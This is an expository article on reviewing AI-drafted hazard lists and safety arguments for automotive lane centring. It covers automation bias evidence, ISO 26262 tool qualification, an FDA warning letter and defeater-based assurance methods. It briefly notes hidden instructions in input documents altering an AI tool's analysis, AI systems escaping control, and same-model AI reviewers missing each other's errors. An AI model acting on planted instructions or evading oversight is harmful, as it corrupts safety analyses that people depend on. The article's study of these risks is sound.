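Quizzing a model on the notation proves little, because the answers are in manuals freely available online. Even a model that uses the notation perfectly may be unable to tell whether a claim about an aircraft is true. Graydon and Lehman insist that a safety argument is more than its tree diagram and that evidence is more than a numbered document.

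Graydon and Lehman object to judging AI-drafted safety arguments by how closely they match a human example. The examples were published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have reproduced text it was trained on. They were also small academic examples that leave out much of what aviation standards require. Someone must also show that the human example was good. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

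They also argue that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. Their example is a Google search summary about safety cases for PES, which in their field means programmable electronic systems. The summary explained PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. This is a good reason to be suspicious, but it can't establish an error rate, and a search summary is based on much less information than the output of a drafting tool that receives the system's documents.

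Models have improved since the review was written in May 2025, but most of its objections are about the tests, so newer models don't resolve them. SAFARI addresses two of the objections by using industrial cases instead of small published examples. It still scores models by comparing their answers with human ones, and future models may train on its cases because anyone can now download them.

### What a better test would measure

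Graydon and Lehman want researchers to test the engineers and the tool together, since supervising a draft is a different task from writing one. They list 14 questions, including whether people would still notice evidence against a claim and whether certification would cost less overall. They also want the tool compared fairly with simpler aids such as a printed checklist, which might help just as much if the model's main benefit is reminding engineers of common hazards and argument patterns.

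A trial along those lines could use a new lane-centring system with no published analysis. Researchers would randomly assign comparable teams to work unaided, with a checklist or with an AI tool. Assessors who didn't know which team had written which case would count the missed hazards, wrong ratings and unsupported steps. The researchers would also record each team's hours, including time spent checking drafts. The trial would be expensive, and the assessors could miss hazards too, but it would show whether the tool led to a better safety case.

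Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a smaller test for medical devices. They plan to use unpublished or newly built cases to compare a plain prompt, a model that can search the device's documents, and a full system with checks and expert review. Among other things, they would measure the share of expert-identified hazards that each version finds, the share of its statements that lack support, and the time experts spend on review. They say the system shouldn't count as a success if all it does is list more hazards.

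That system ties every drafted item to its source documents. For example, if the maker of an infusion pump changes how the pump detects a blocked tube, the system finds the related requirements, tests, complaints and earlier hazards. It drafts a possible hazard, that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine. It attaches the documents it used, lists the assumption that staff rely on the alarm, and flags the entry as a possible duplicate. An expert then accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the entry, and gives reasons for important decisions.

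This is a proposal, so there are no results yet. Linking each statement to its source should make invented facts easier to catch and save some searching. It helps less with hazards that none of the documents mention.

### The case for using drafts anyway

Clegg (2024) asked whether a tool that works "quickly but badly" could still be useful for safety analysis. It could be useful for finding hazards, because engineers can discard a bad suggestion in seconds, whereas a missed hazard may go unnoticed until someone has an accident. If 25 of 100 drafted scenarios are valid, and one of those is a hazard the engineers had forgotten, such as old painted lines at roadworks, the list was worth an afternoon's reading.

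Companies also have a practical reason to want help identifying hazards. According to *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, a sufficiently complete list of hazards usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, which become a bottleneck as systems grow more complex. The institute doesn't recommend simply asking a chatbot for hazards, because the output is often inconsistent and hard to trace, and its own tool leaves the engineer in charge.

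In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) built a series of prompts that turns a description of a vehicle function into safety requirements and checks them for repetition and contradictions. Experts from several companies judged each version, and a team at one company tried the prototype and assessed its efficiency. Finding contradictions seems a promising use, because an engineer can confirm one by reading two sentences side by side.

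*Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, likewise describes the promised efficiency gains as substantial but warns that the tools still make errors and that their output may not be good enough for safety-critical systems. Graydon and Lehman also doubt the savings. They argue that the hard part is the thinking, and that a tool that does the typing may tempt people to think less.

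The evidence supports using an AI draft to add to a list that engineers have made themselves, but not to replace that list, because a draft can be incomplete even if every entry is valid. SAFARI's results are bad enough that engineers should set the ASIL ratings without AI drafts.

### Which errors a reader can see

How dangerous an error is depends partly on whether anybody is likely to notice it. These invented examples for lane centring run from the easiest to spot to the hardest:

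| Error | In the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "Bench test BT-114 confirms the torque limit", but there is no BT-114 | Looking for the report |
| Wrong rating | Steering off a bend at speed is C1, easy for the driver to control | Rating the hazard without seeing the draft's answer |
| Lost context | "The car drifts out of its lane", with no mention of the wet bend | Comparing the entry with the full scenario |
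| Missing hazard | Nothing about old painted lines at roadworks | A separate analysis, or an accident |

Software can check that a cited report exists, but a person has to read the report to judge whether it supports the statement. Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest that experts grade each source as directly supporting, partially supporting, not supporting or contradicting the statement.

A reviewer can at least see a wrong rating in the draft. Software can confirm that S3, E4 and C1 make ASIL B, but it can't check whether C1 was the right controllability rating. Experienced engineers also disagree about some ratings, so a reviewer who doubts one may accept it anyway.

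Lost context is harder to notice than a false statement because the sentence that remains is true. If the hazard list records only that the car drifts out of its lane, a reviewer who reads nothing else has no reason to object, and may rate the hazard as if the road were dry and straight.

Reviewers can't find a missing hazard by checking the entries in the draft. Comparing the draft with an expert's list reveals only the omissions that the expert thought of, so the draft can get a perfect score even when both lists miss the same hazard.

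## How engineers accept, correct or reject AI output

To find hazards that an AI draft leaves out, engineers need to finish their own analysis before they open the draft. Otherwise they may follow its reasoning and miss the same hazards.

### From draft to decision

The procedure below is for a hazard list, but it also suits requirements, tests and argument steps.

1. Keep the draft outside the safety case, and let no claim, requirement or test depend on it yet.
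2. Check that each entry's sources exist, apply to this system and support the entry.
3. Compare the draft with a list that engineers made without seeing it.
4. Search for hazards missing from both lists.
5. Accept, correct or reject each entry.
6. Record the reason for every decision, including acceptance.
7. Have a second person approve the decisions that could do most harm if they were wrong.

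Keeping the draft out of the safety case is easier if every entry has a status. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes six statuses for a related task, estimating how likely nuclear plant operators are to make a mistake: unsupported, sourced, needing an analyst's judgement, accepted after review, rejected after review, and not applicable. Certain gaps, such as a missing page of a plant procedure, stop the analysis from moving to the next step. For lane centring, nobody would write a requirement for a hazard while it is still marked "unsupported". Hildebrandt calls for research on whether the scheme reduces errors.

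Reviewers need to check that a cited document exists and that it can support the claim. Hildebrandt separates general guidance, which can define a term, from local evidence, which can show what happens at a particular plant. Similarly, ISO 26262 can define controllability but can't show that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. When Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA drafting tool analyse itself, the hazards it listed included hidden instructions in an input document altering the analysis and details carrying over from an earlier project. A reviewer should therefore check that the car has the parts an entry mentions.

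Hazards that appear in only one list deserve the most time. If a hazard is only in the draft, the engineers may have forgotten it or the tool may have generated a false one. If it is only in the engineers' list, the draft omitted it, and the team should count how often that happens.

To find what both lists missed, the team can go through each part of the system and each condition in the operating context, read accident and recall records, and ask people who worked on neither list. A road-maintenance crew, for example, might immediately think of old painted lines at roadworks. The team still needs to do this search when it uses an AI tool. Fraunhofer IKS tested its hazard-identification tool on a small manufacturing example and found that it took less expert effort than workshops but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts alone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss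 of Control Risk* (2026), which used a language model to suggest ways that AI systems could escape control, presents its results as candidates rather than a complete list.

Some entries need more scrutiny than others. *Culture Clashes* sorts engineering uses of language models by how much the model does on its own, how much the result matters and how easily people can inspect it. Correcting the spelling of a requirement leaves little to the model and matters little, while rating a hazard matters a lot. The paper also warns against unwarranted rejection. An engineer who dismisses a real hazard because a machine suggested it makes the hazard list worse, so a rejection needs a reason too.

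The second reviewer should approve every hazard with the highest severity, every decision to reject a hazard or lower its rating, and the statement that the list is complete enough to use. They should decide before learning the first reviewer's decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice made doctors about equally inaccurate whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. A second reviewer could therefore defer to a respected colleague as easily as to an AI.

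A second AI tool can challenge the draft at chosen points, for example by listing every statement that the sources don't support. Hildebrandt recommends this but warns that two agents running on the same model can miss the same errors. He leaves the decision with the human analyst.

### Three decisions from one draft

These invented entries come from one drafted hazard list for lane centring.

| | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
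|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The detector finds no markings, and the tracker carries on along the old lane into a bend | The car drifts out of its lane; easy for the driver to control (C1) | The rear wheels steer the wrong way and the car spins |
| Sources | System description 1.6 confirms that the tracker extrapolates | The scenario given to the tool includes a wet bend | System description 1.6 has no rear-wheel steering |
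| Engineers' own list | Same hazard | Same hazard, on a wet bend, rated C3 | Nothing similar |
| Final entry | Unchanged | The car drifts out of its lane on a wet bend at 31 m/s; hard to control (C3) | None |
| Reason | The engineers found it separately, and the description supports it | The driver has less grip and less time than C1 assumes | The car doesn't have this part |
| Follow-up | Link to the 0.94-second limit on extrapolation | Look for other entries that omit the weather | Look for other details from the wrong car |
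| Decision | R. Mensah, 12 February 2026 | R. Mensah, 12 February 2026 |
| Second approval | D. Hughes, 13 February 2026 | D. Hughes, 13 February 2026 |

The corrected entry has the two faults that Wu and colleagues found repeatedly in their SAFARI test, missing context and misjudged controllability. The rejected entry shows why the follow-up matters. If the tool took rear-wheel steering from another project, it may also have taken less obvious details, such as a speed limit or the car's width.

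An engineer's reason for accepting, correcting or rejecting an entry should be specific enough that it would be false if attached to the wrong entry. "The car doesn't have this part" meets that standard, but "Reviewed, no comments" would fit any entry. Somebody should read a sample of the reasons to catch the generic ones.

The engineers' own list also included the old painted lines at roadworks, which were not in the draft. The engineers add this hazard to the safety case as a human-written entry and note the omission.

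### Four ways to divide the work

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares four ways for engineers to work with an AI tool and scores each by the share of all real hazards it finds. Siddique worries less about wrong entries in the AI's hazard list than about a plausible list narrowing what the engineers go on to think of, which is the "shadow" in the title.

| Arrangement | Order of work | Hazards found |
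|---|---|---|
| AI first | The tool drafts a list and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Three engineers and the tool work separately, and a lead analyst combines their lists | 88% |
| AI for paperwork | Engineers do the analysis; the tool formats it and looks up standards | 84% |
| Engineer first | An engineer makes a list, and the tool then looks for gaps | 90% |

An engineer working alone finds 85%, so reviewing an AI draft comes out 17 percentage points worse than not using AI at all. With Siddique's numbers filled in, the formulas are:

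```
h = 0.85   chance that an engineer alone finds a given hazard
a = 0.65   chance that the tool finds it

AI first           a + (1 − a) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × h     = 0.680
Independent        1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × (1 − h)³ × (1 − a)    = 0.879
AI for paperwork   h × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5)                        = 0.837
Engineer first     h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a                 = 0.898
```

In the AI-first formula, the engineer can add only hazards that the tool missed, and four factors reduce the chance of finding them. The draft's breakdown of the problem leaves 80% of hazards within the engineer's reach. The engineer spends 30% of the effort looking for new hazards and the rest checking the draft. The engineer doubts findings that aren't in the draft and keeps only 70% of them. Managers who have seen the tool finish in minutes allow 60% of the usual time. Multiplied together, these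 factors cut the engineer's detection rate to about a tenth of normal, so someone who would normally find 85% of hazards finds less than 9% of the ones the tool missed.

In the independent arrangement, 0.3 × 0.4 represents blind spots that the engineers and the tool share. The paperwork formula includes a 3% chance that some real safety judgement ends up in the tool's part of the work, which would affect half the hazards. In the engineer-first formula, one 0.7 is the share of the tool's good suggestions that the engineer accepts, and the other is the share of its ability that the tool keeps after reading the engineer's list.

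All these numbers are assumptions. Siddique chose them as plausible and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

Some of his sums are also wrong or misleading. He calculates how good the tool must be before AI-first work matches an engineer working alone, and prints 0.74. His own formula gives a higher figure:

```
x = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85             = 0.0857
a ≥ (0.85 − 0.0857) / (1 − 0.0857)           = 0.836
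```

A company that relied on the 0.74 figure might approve a tool that finds 75% of hazards. By the same formula, the engineer and the tool together would find 77%, still well below 85%.

The comparison between AI-first and independent work is unfair because the first has one engineer and the second has three. With three reviewers, the AI-first score rises from 0.680 to 0.732. The three independent engineers score 0.879 with the tool and 0.878 without it, so almost all of that arrangement's advantage comes from having three people.

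With one engineer and the tool working independently, the formula gives 0.843, slightly less than the 0.85 for the engineer alone. That can't be right, since combining two lists never removes a hazard. The discrepancy arises because the formula deducts for shared blind spots and the 0.85 baseline doesn't. Applying the same deduction to one engineer without the tool gives 0.775, so the tool adds about 7 percentage points to one engineer's result and almost nothing to that of three engineers.

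Siddique also writes that time pressure affects the independent and engineer-first arrangements, but leaves it out of both formulas. He suggests that engineers working independently under time pressure keep about 85% of their ability. Applying that figure to the engineer-first formula lowers its result from 0.898 to 0.811, which is worse than an unhurried engineer without AI. The engineer-first arrangement loses its advantage over that unhurried engineer once time pressure reduces ability by more than about 8%.

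The ranking therefore shouldn't decide which arrangement a team uses. There is a simpler reason to start with the engineers, and it doesn't depend on the numbers. If they make their own list in the usual amount of time, and nobody later removes a valid entry, the tool's suggestions can only add to the hazards found. Starting with the tool doesn't guarantee this. The time matters as much as the order, so a manager shouldn't shorten the schedule until the team has measured what it would lose.

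Siddique's score counts only hazards found, so it doesn't penalize a tool for adding 500 worthless entries to the list, even though someone has to read them all.

### Measured automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less carefully for what it missed. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The experiments below come from data checking and medicine, so the rates they measured can't simply be applied to safety engineering.

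*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,784 online workers checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and included deliberate errors. The workers caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

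Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the 31% may be partly due to difficult rules rather than trust in the AI. The pattern is still a warning for safety work, where spotting the important errors usually requires knowledge of the system. For example, a wrong controllability rating is more like a misapplied reporting rule than a mistyped digit.

Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they missed more errors than those who only had to mark them. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also changed fewer correct suggestions, but in a hazard list a missed error can do more harm than an unnecessary change. A review form that requires one click to accept an entry but a paragraph to correct it creates the same incentive to accept, so there is a good case for requiring a written explanation either way. A cash bonus for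 the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Experts can follow wrong suggestions too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
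|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a real system would produce, and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures probably don't describe everyday screening.

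Training may not be enough either. In another trial, 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, yet those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

A study of ten British breast-screening readers comes closest to the problem of missing hazards. Without AI, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when they worked with the AI and it flagged nothing suspicious. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully when a machine flags nothing.

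Those two percentages allow a rough check on Siddique's assumptions. The readers kept about 55% of their ability to find what the AI missed, while his formula leaves engineers with about 10%. With 55%, AI-first work would find 81% of hazards instead of 68%, and would match an engineer working alone if the tool found 72%. His tool finds 65%, so AI-first work would still do worse than the engineer alone, but by much less. Looking for tumours in an image is very different from thinking of hazards, so the calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on the share of their ability that engineers keep, which has not been measured.

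Evidence also suggests that experts doing their usual work are less easily misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, or gave experts a task unlike their own. Where experts did work that matched their jobs, studies found much weaker bias or none. A safety engineer who will sign the hazard list may therefore check it more carefully than an online worker paid about £2, but may not if there are 400 entries to approve by Friday.

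AI can also improve experts' work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reduced the reading workload by 44%. But when 50 doctors were tested on complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

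Sánchez suggests, as an untested explanation, that the difference lies in how easily people can check the output. A radiologist can look at the spot that the AI marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this explanation is right, engineers will review a tool's claim that requirement 12 contradicts requirement 40 much more reliably than its list of hazards.

Engineers who always start from an AI draft might also become worse at working without one. When experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but a team that relies on its own analysis to check AI output has good reason to keep practising that analysis unaided.

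### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A team can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors instead of relying on figures from medicine. For example, it can plant errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find.

In an invented example, a colleague outside the review plants 20 errors in a drafted hazard list. The reviewers catch 15 of them, and also find 30 real errors:

```
share of planted errors caught    15 / 20      = 0.75
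real errors in total              30 / 0.75    = 40
real errors remaining             40 − 30      = 10
```

About ten real errors probably remain. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would leave about 3 to 29 real errors. Even if only three remain, the list needs another review.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the colleague planted only wrong digits, reviewers who performed like the participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues would catch 82% of them. If they also found 30 real errors, they would estimate that about 7 remain. But if finding the real errors required knowledge of the rules, and the reviewers caught only 31% of them, about 67 would remain. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the tool has made, in similar proportions.

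The colleague can also plant omissions by deleting confirmed hazards from the draft and counting how many the reviewers restore. This gives the team its own figure to compare with the 39% in the screening study. Whoever plants the errors must list them and undo every one after the test, because any left in place would weaken the safety case.

Another estimate uses the overlap between two analyses made separately. Suppose the engineers find 24 valid hazards, the AI tool finds 20, and 16 are in both lists (again, invented numbers):

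```
hazards in total     24 × 20 / 16    = 30
hazards found        24 + 20 − 16    = 28
hazards missing      30 − 28         = 2
```

The tool found 16 of the 24 hazards the engineers identified, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 30 in total, because it found 20.

This works only if neither analyst saw the other's list. Suppose the tool drafts first, and the engineers copy all 20 of its hazards before adding the 8 that only they found. Their list now has 28 entries and includes everything in the tool's list:

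```
hazards in total     28 × 20 / 20    = 28
hazards found        28 + 20 − 20    = 28
hazards missing      28 − 28         = 0
```

The estimate has fallen to zero, but the two hazards are still missing. Copying makes the overlap perfect, so the estimate would be zero however many hazards both had missed.

Separate lists can mislead in a similar way when both analysts are likely to overlook the same hazards. If ten more hazards exist that neither the engineers nor the tool would ever think of, the first calculation still gives a total of 30 when the true number is 40. Two runs of the same model are especially likely to have this problem. The estimate also depends on people correctly judging which entries describe the same hazard. If two of the 16 matches are mistaken, the estimate of missing hazards rises from 2 to about 4. A high estimate is best used as a warning that the search isn't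 finished, but a low one can't prove that the search is complete.

### Whether human review replaces tool qualification

Carmakers already have rules in ISO 26262 for deciding how far to trust a software tool. For each use of a tool, engineers assess tool impact (TI), meaning whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into safety-related work or hide one. They also assess tool error detection (TD), meaning how confident they are that they would prevent or notice such an error. TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

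| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool can't introduce or hide an error | Any | TCL1 |
| TI2: it can | TD1: high confidence | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TD2: medium confidence | TCL2 |
| TI2 | TD3: low confidence | TCL3 |

The team doesn't have to qualify the tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), but at TCL2 and TCL3 it must do so, for instance by testing the tool against its requirements or examining the maker's development process. Despite the name, a higher level means the team needs more evidence before it can trust the tool.

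A tool that drafts hazards belongs in TI2. A team may then argue that an engineer reviews everything the tool produces and will catch its errors, so error detection is TD1, the tool confidence level is TCL1, and the tool needs no qualification.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an engineer's review will reveal the AI's errors. The reviewers in the planted-error example missed a quarter of the errors, which hardly justifies high confidence in detection. Reviews and later tests are even less likely to reveal a missing hazard. The team should therefore rate detection separately for each kind of error. TD1 may be fair for citations of nonexistent reports, because software can find them. For missing hazards, the team needs an independent list of hazards and some evidence of how well it reveals omissions.

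NVIDIA has applied these ratings to a tool that reviews software requirements for its DriveOS platform instead of writing them. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how the tool looks for requirements that are wrong, incomplete, inconsistent or badly broken down. The paper rates the tool TI2 because it can hide an error, and TD1 because of safeguards in the tool, rules for using it and checks later in development. The expected result is TCL1. The tool also has a separate AI-use rating of AI-TU1, which means lower risk, because it can't change a requirement by itself.

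They also rule out using the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Its findings can support a human review but not replace it. They tune the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss defects, since an unnecessary check does less harm than a hidden error.

This is a much better use of AI than drafting with a quick review afterwards, because people have already written the requirements and a false alarm leads an engineer to recheck one. The tool can also wrongly report that a requirement is sound, which is the same kind of error as when the AI in the screening study failed to flag a cancer. Di Miscio and Saracino list this as a risk to safety, but their presentation gives no measurements of how often engineers catch it.

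They also justify the tool by the amount of work. Thousands of documents and requirements produce tens of millions of possible pairs, and checking them by hand would take tens of thousands of working days. If people can't check all the pairs, the only check on many of them may be that the tool didn't flag them. Human review can support TD1 only for the pairs that people examine.

NVIDIA plans to let AI generate material later, with AI reviewers checking it and people supervising both. The reviewer might then miss some of the generating model's mistakes because both models have the same weaknesses. ISO 26262 rates a tool for a particular use, so a TCL1 rating for checking human work shouldn't carry over to checking AI drafts.

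The 2026 committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, an international specification, covers AI-based software tools in Annex C. According to Siddique, the annex treats a tool's output as either correct or incorrect and addresses whether people can catch the incorrect output. He objects that a plausible but incomplete hazard list doesn't count as a malfunction, even though it can make the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing. He would assess the whole way of working instead of the tool alone.

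The same tool can be harmless in one workflow and dangerous in another. ISO 26262 partly accounts for this, because its detection rating depends on how people use the tool. But a team that assesses its workflow still needs to test the tool, because it can't plan its checks without knowing what the tool tends to get wrong.

Human review can therefore justify TCL1 when people can find the tool's errors without relying on the tool, and the team has measured how often they do. If the team can't show this, it should choose TD2 or TD3 and qualify the tool. Qualifying a language model may be difficult, and Fraunhofer IKS lists the qualification of AI-based tools as an open question. It is usually easier to have engineers finish their own list before they use the tool. The tool's omissions then can't remove anything from the analysis, and reviewers only have to judge its additions.

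### The FDA's warning about AI-written documents

Failing to review AI output can lead to regulatory action, as it did for a drug maker in Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026, published as *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes it as the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

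The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. The FDA found that it had violated those rules by not checking the documents for accuracy and compliance. The company had also sold its products without showing that its manufacturing process reliably makes what it should, a step called process validation. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

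Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter can't show how much harm the AI documents caused or how often other companies make the same mistake. It concerns drug manufacturing, so it sets no rule for a carmaker's safety case.

The FDA didn't forbid the company to use AI, but if it starts making drugs again, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work. That person is then responsible for finding wrong specifications and procedures. The missing validation is a different kind of error, because someone who learned the rules only from the same AI agent could have read every document carefully and still not known that the company had to validate its process.

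## Looking for faults in the argument before submission

A safety case can still be bad after a team has reviewed every AI-drafted entry and checked every test report, because accurate evidence may not support the claim it is cited for. In the steering example, both reports were correct, but a faulty motor could still turn the wheel. Before submission, somebody has to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence.

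### Attacking one branch of the lane-centring case

This invented branch uses the test from trace record TR-0147:

```
G-16  Claim: on sunny highways, the tracker never goes 0.94 seconds
│            without a new lane marking
└─ S-09  Step: a detector that finds most markings leaves no long gaps
    └─ G-17  Claim: the detector finds more than 91% of real markings
        └─ TEST-0912  Evidence: 22,704 of 24,000 found,
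                      lower confidence limit 0.938
```

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) sorts defeaters by what they attack. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim may be false. An undercutting defeater is a reason a step in the argument may fail even if everything below it is true.

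An undermining defeater for TEST-0912 is that the image labellers overlooked faint markings. Those markings would be missing from the 24,000 labelled markings, and the detector probably missed them too. The team asks other people to relabel a sample, and estimates from it that the original labellers overlooked 400 markings. If the detector missed all 400, its recall would be 22,704 out of 24,400, or 0.930, with a lower limit of about 0.92. The claim needs a lower limit of 0.91, so it still holds. It would fail only if the labellers had overlooked more than about 700 markings. The team marks the defeater as refuted and keeps the calculation in case someone raises the same doubt.

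A rebutting defeater for G-16 is that a lorry might spill sand over the markings. The car travels 29 metres in 0.94 seconds, so 30 metres of sand would make the claim false. Nobody can rule out such a spill. It would be better to write this exception into the claim, where the person who accepts the case will read it. The team could instead accept it as a remaining doubt, because such spills are rare and the driver can see the sand, but the word "never" in the claim would still be untrue.

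The undercutting defeater for S-09 is that the detector's misses may cluster. TEST-0912 scored separate images, with an average of 40 markings from each drive, so it could not show how long any gap in detection lasted. The 1,296 misses might be spread evenly or concentrated under bridges. The defeater holds, and it leaves G-16 and every claim that depends on it unsupported, even though the test report is accurate. It does not affect G-17.

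The team then replays complete recordings of the drives and finds a gap of 1.4 seconds in the shadow of a bridge. G-16 is therefore false as well as unsupported, and rewriting the argument won't make the car safe. The team can retrain the detector or add a runtime monitor, a program that detects the gap while the car is moving and warns the driver. The monitor would also help with the sand, but either change needs its own evidence.

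### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the author builds the case around doubts. Each doubt about a claim or an argument step begins with "Unless", and each doubt about evidence begins with "But". The author adds evidence or reasoning to eliminate the doubt, then looks for doubts about that answer. For lane centring, "Unless the detector's misses occur together" would appear directly under S-09, where a reviewer could hardly overlook it.

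A branch can end in two ways besides leaving the doubt as a residual risk. "Assumed OK" means the answer to a doubt is obvious enough to need no more evidence. "Is OK" means a step can't fail, because its conclusion has the same meaning as its premise. The author stops when every branch has ended. "Assumed OK" is the weak point because an author who is tired of the work will find more things obvious, so someone else should approve each use of it.

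### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a stricter way of writing the positive argument. It limits authors to the five kinds of step described earlier and has them explain in writing why each step works. The claims below a step must guarantee the claim above it, not just make it likely. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a step that only "strongly suggests" its conclusion is either wrong or missing a claim. S-09, for example, is missing the claim that the detector's misses are spread out, and once somebody has written that claim down, it clearly needs testing.

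The method also separates what a test measured from what the team wants to conclude. For example, the detector found 22,704 of 24,000 markings in a test, but the team still needs an argument about the roads, the labels and the length of the gaps to conclude that it finds enough markings to steer by.

The author then searches for defeaters. In the method's software, an open defeater makes the part of the case it attacks "unsupported", and that status spreads upwards to the top claim. The team can't close the case until it has refuted the defeater, changed the case or the system to deal with it, or accepted it as a residual risk. The details are in a report by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, and two of them deserve care:

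- The software assumes that every argument step is sound until somebody attaches a defeater. A step that nobody has read therefore has the same status as one that three experts have examined, so the team should also record who reviewed each step.
- The software counts an accepted residual risk as false when it works out whether the top claim holds. A team in a hurry could close the case by accepting awkward doubts. Whoever decides on the case has to read the list of accepted risks as well as the top claim.

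Assurance 2.0 has a stricter stopping rule than eliminative argumentation. The team may stop only when it is confident that no remaining doubt, including any it hasn't thought of, would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this indefeasibility and admit that it is very demanding. The rule depends on a good search for doubts, and the 2024 report on defeaters leaves search methods to a separate document. To support a claim that the team has found all hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that it diligently followed an accepted method, but a diligent team could still overlook the old painted lines at roadworks.

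One workable way to look for faults is to bring in people who haven't seen the safety case and stop when their new doubts no longer change anything. If time is short, the order in which doubts are addressed matters, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank open defeaters (unresolved doubts about the argument) so that the most significant come first.

### Whether an argument should have a confidence score

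A manager who receives 300 pages of argument may reasonably ask how confident the engineers are in it. Engineers can use statistics to calculate their confidence in the result of a single test, but combining many judgements into one number for the whole argument is disputed.

Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and the team is 95% confident in each. The combined figure depends on how the doubts are related:

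```
doubts unrelated             0.95⁵           = 0.77
doubts always coincide       0.95            = 0.95
doubts never coincide        1 − 5 × 0.05    = 0.75
```

The team rarely knows which line applies. None of the figures allows for a sixth claim that the team forgot, either.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence scores. The inventors had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a sensible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and got implausible answers from every technique. They concluded that the techniques needed much more validation before anybody used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

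For example, suppose 19 of a car's 20 hazards have been fully dealt with, but nobody has examined the other one, steering into oncoming traffic. A technique that averages the hazards would score the safety case at 95%.

Counting doubts has a similar problem. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the inventors of eliminative argumentation proposed recording confidence as the number of doubts resolved out of the number identified. A team that has resolved 18 of 20 doubts, with two serious ones still open, could add 80 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 98 of 100. The inventors didn't intend the pair of numbers as a fraction or a probability, but a busy reader will probably treat it as one.

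In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the team first makes the argument logically sound and only then attaches probabilities to it, so a good score elsewhere can't make up for a missing step. As *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes, they also reject a single score, and instead assess the logic, the probabilities, the defeaters and the residual risks.

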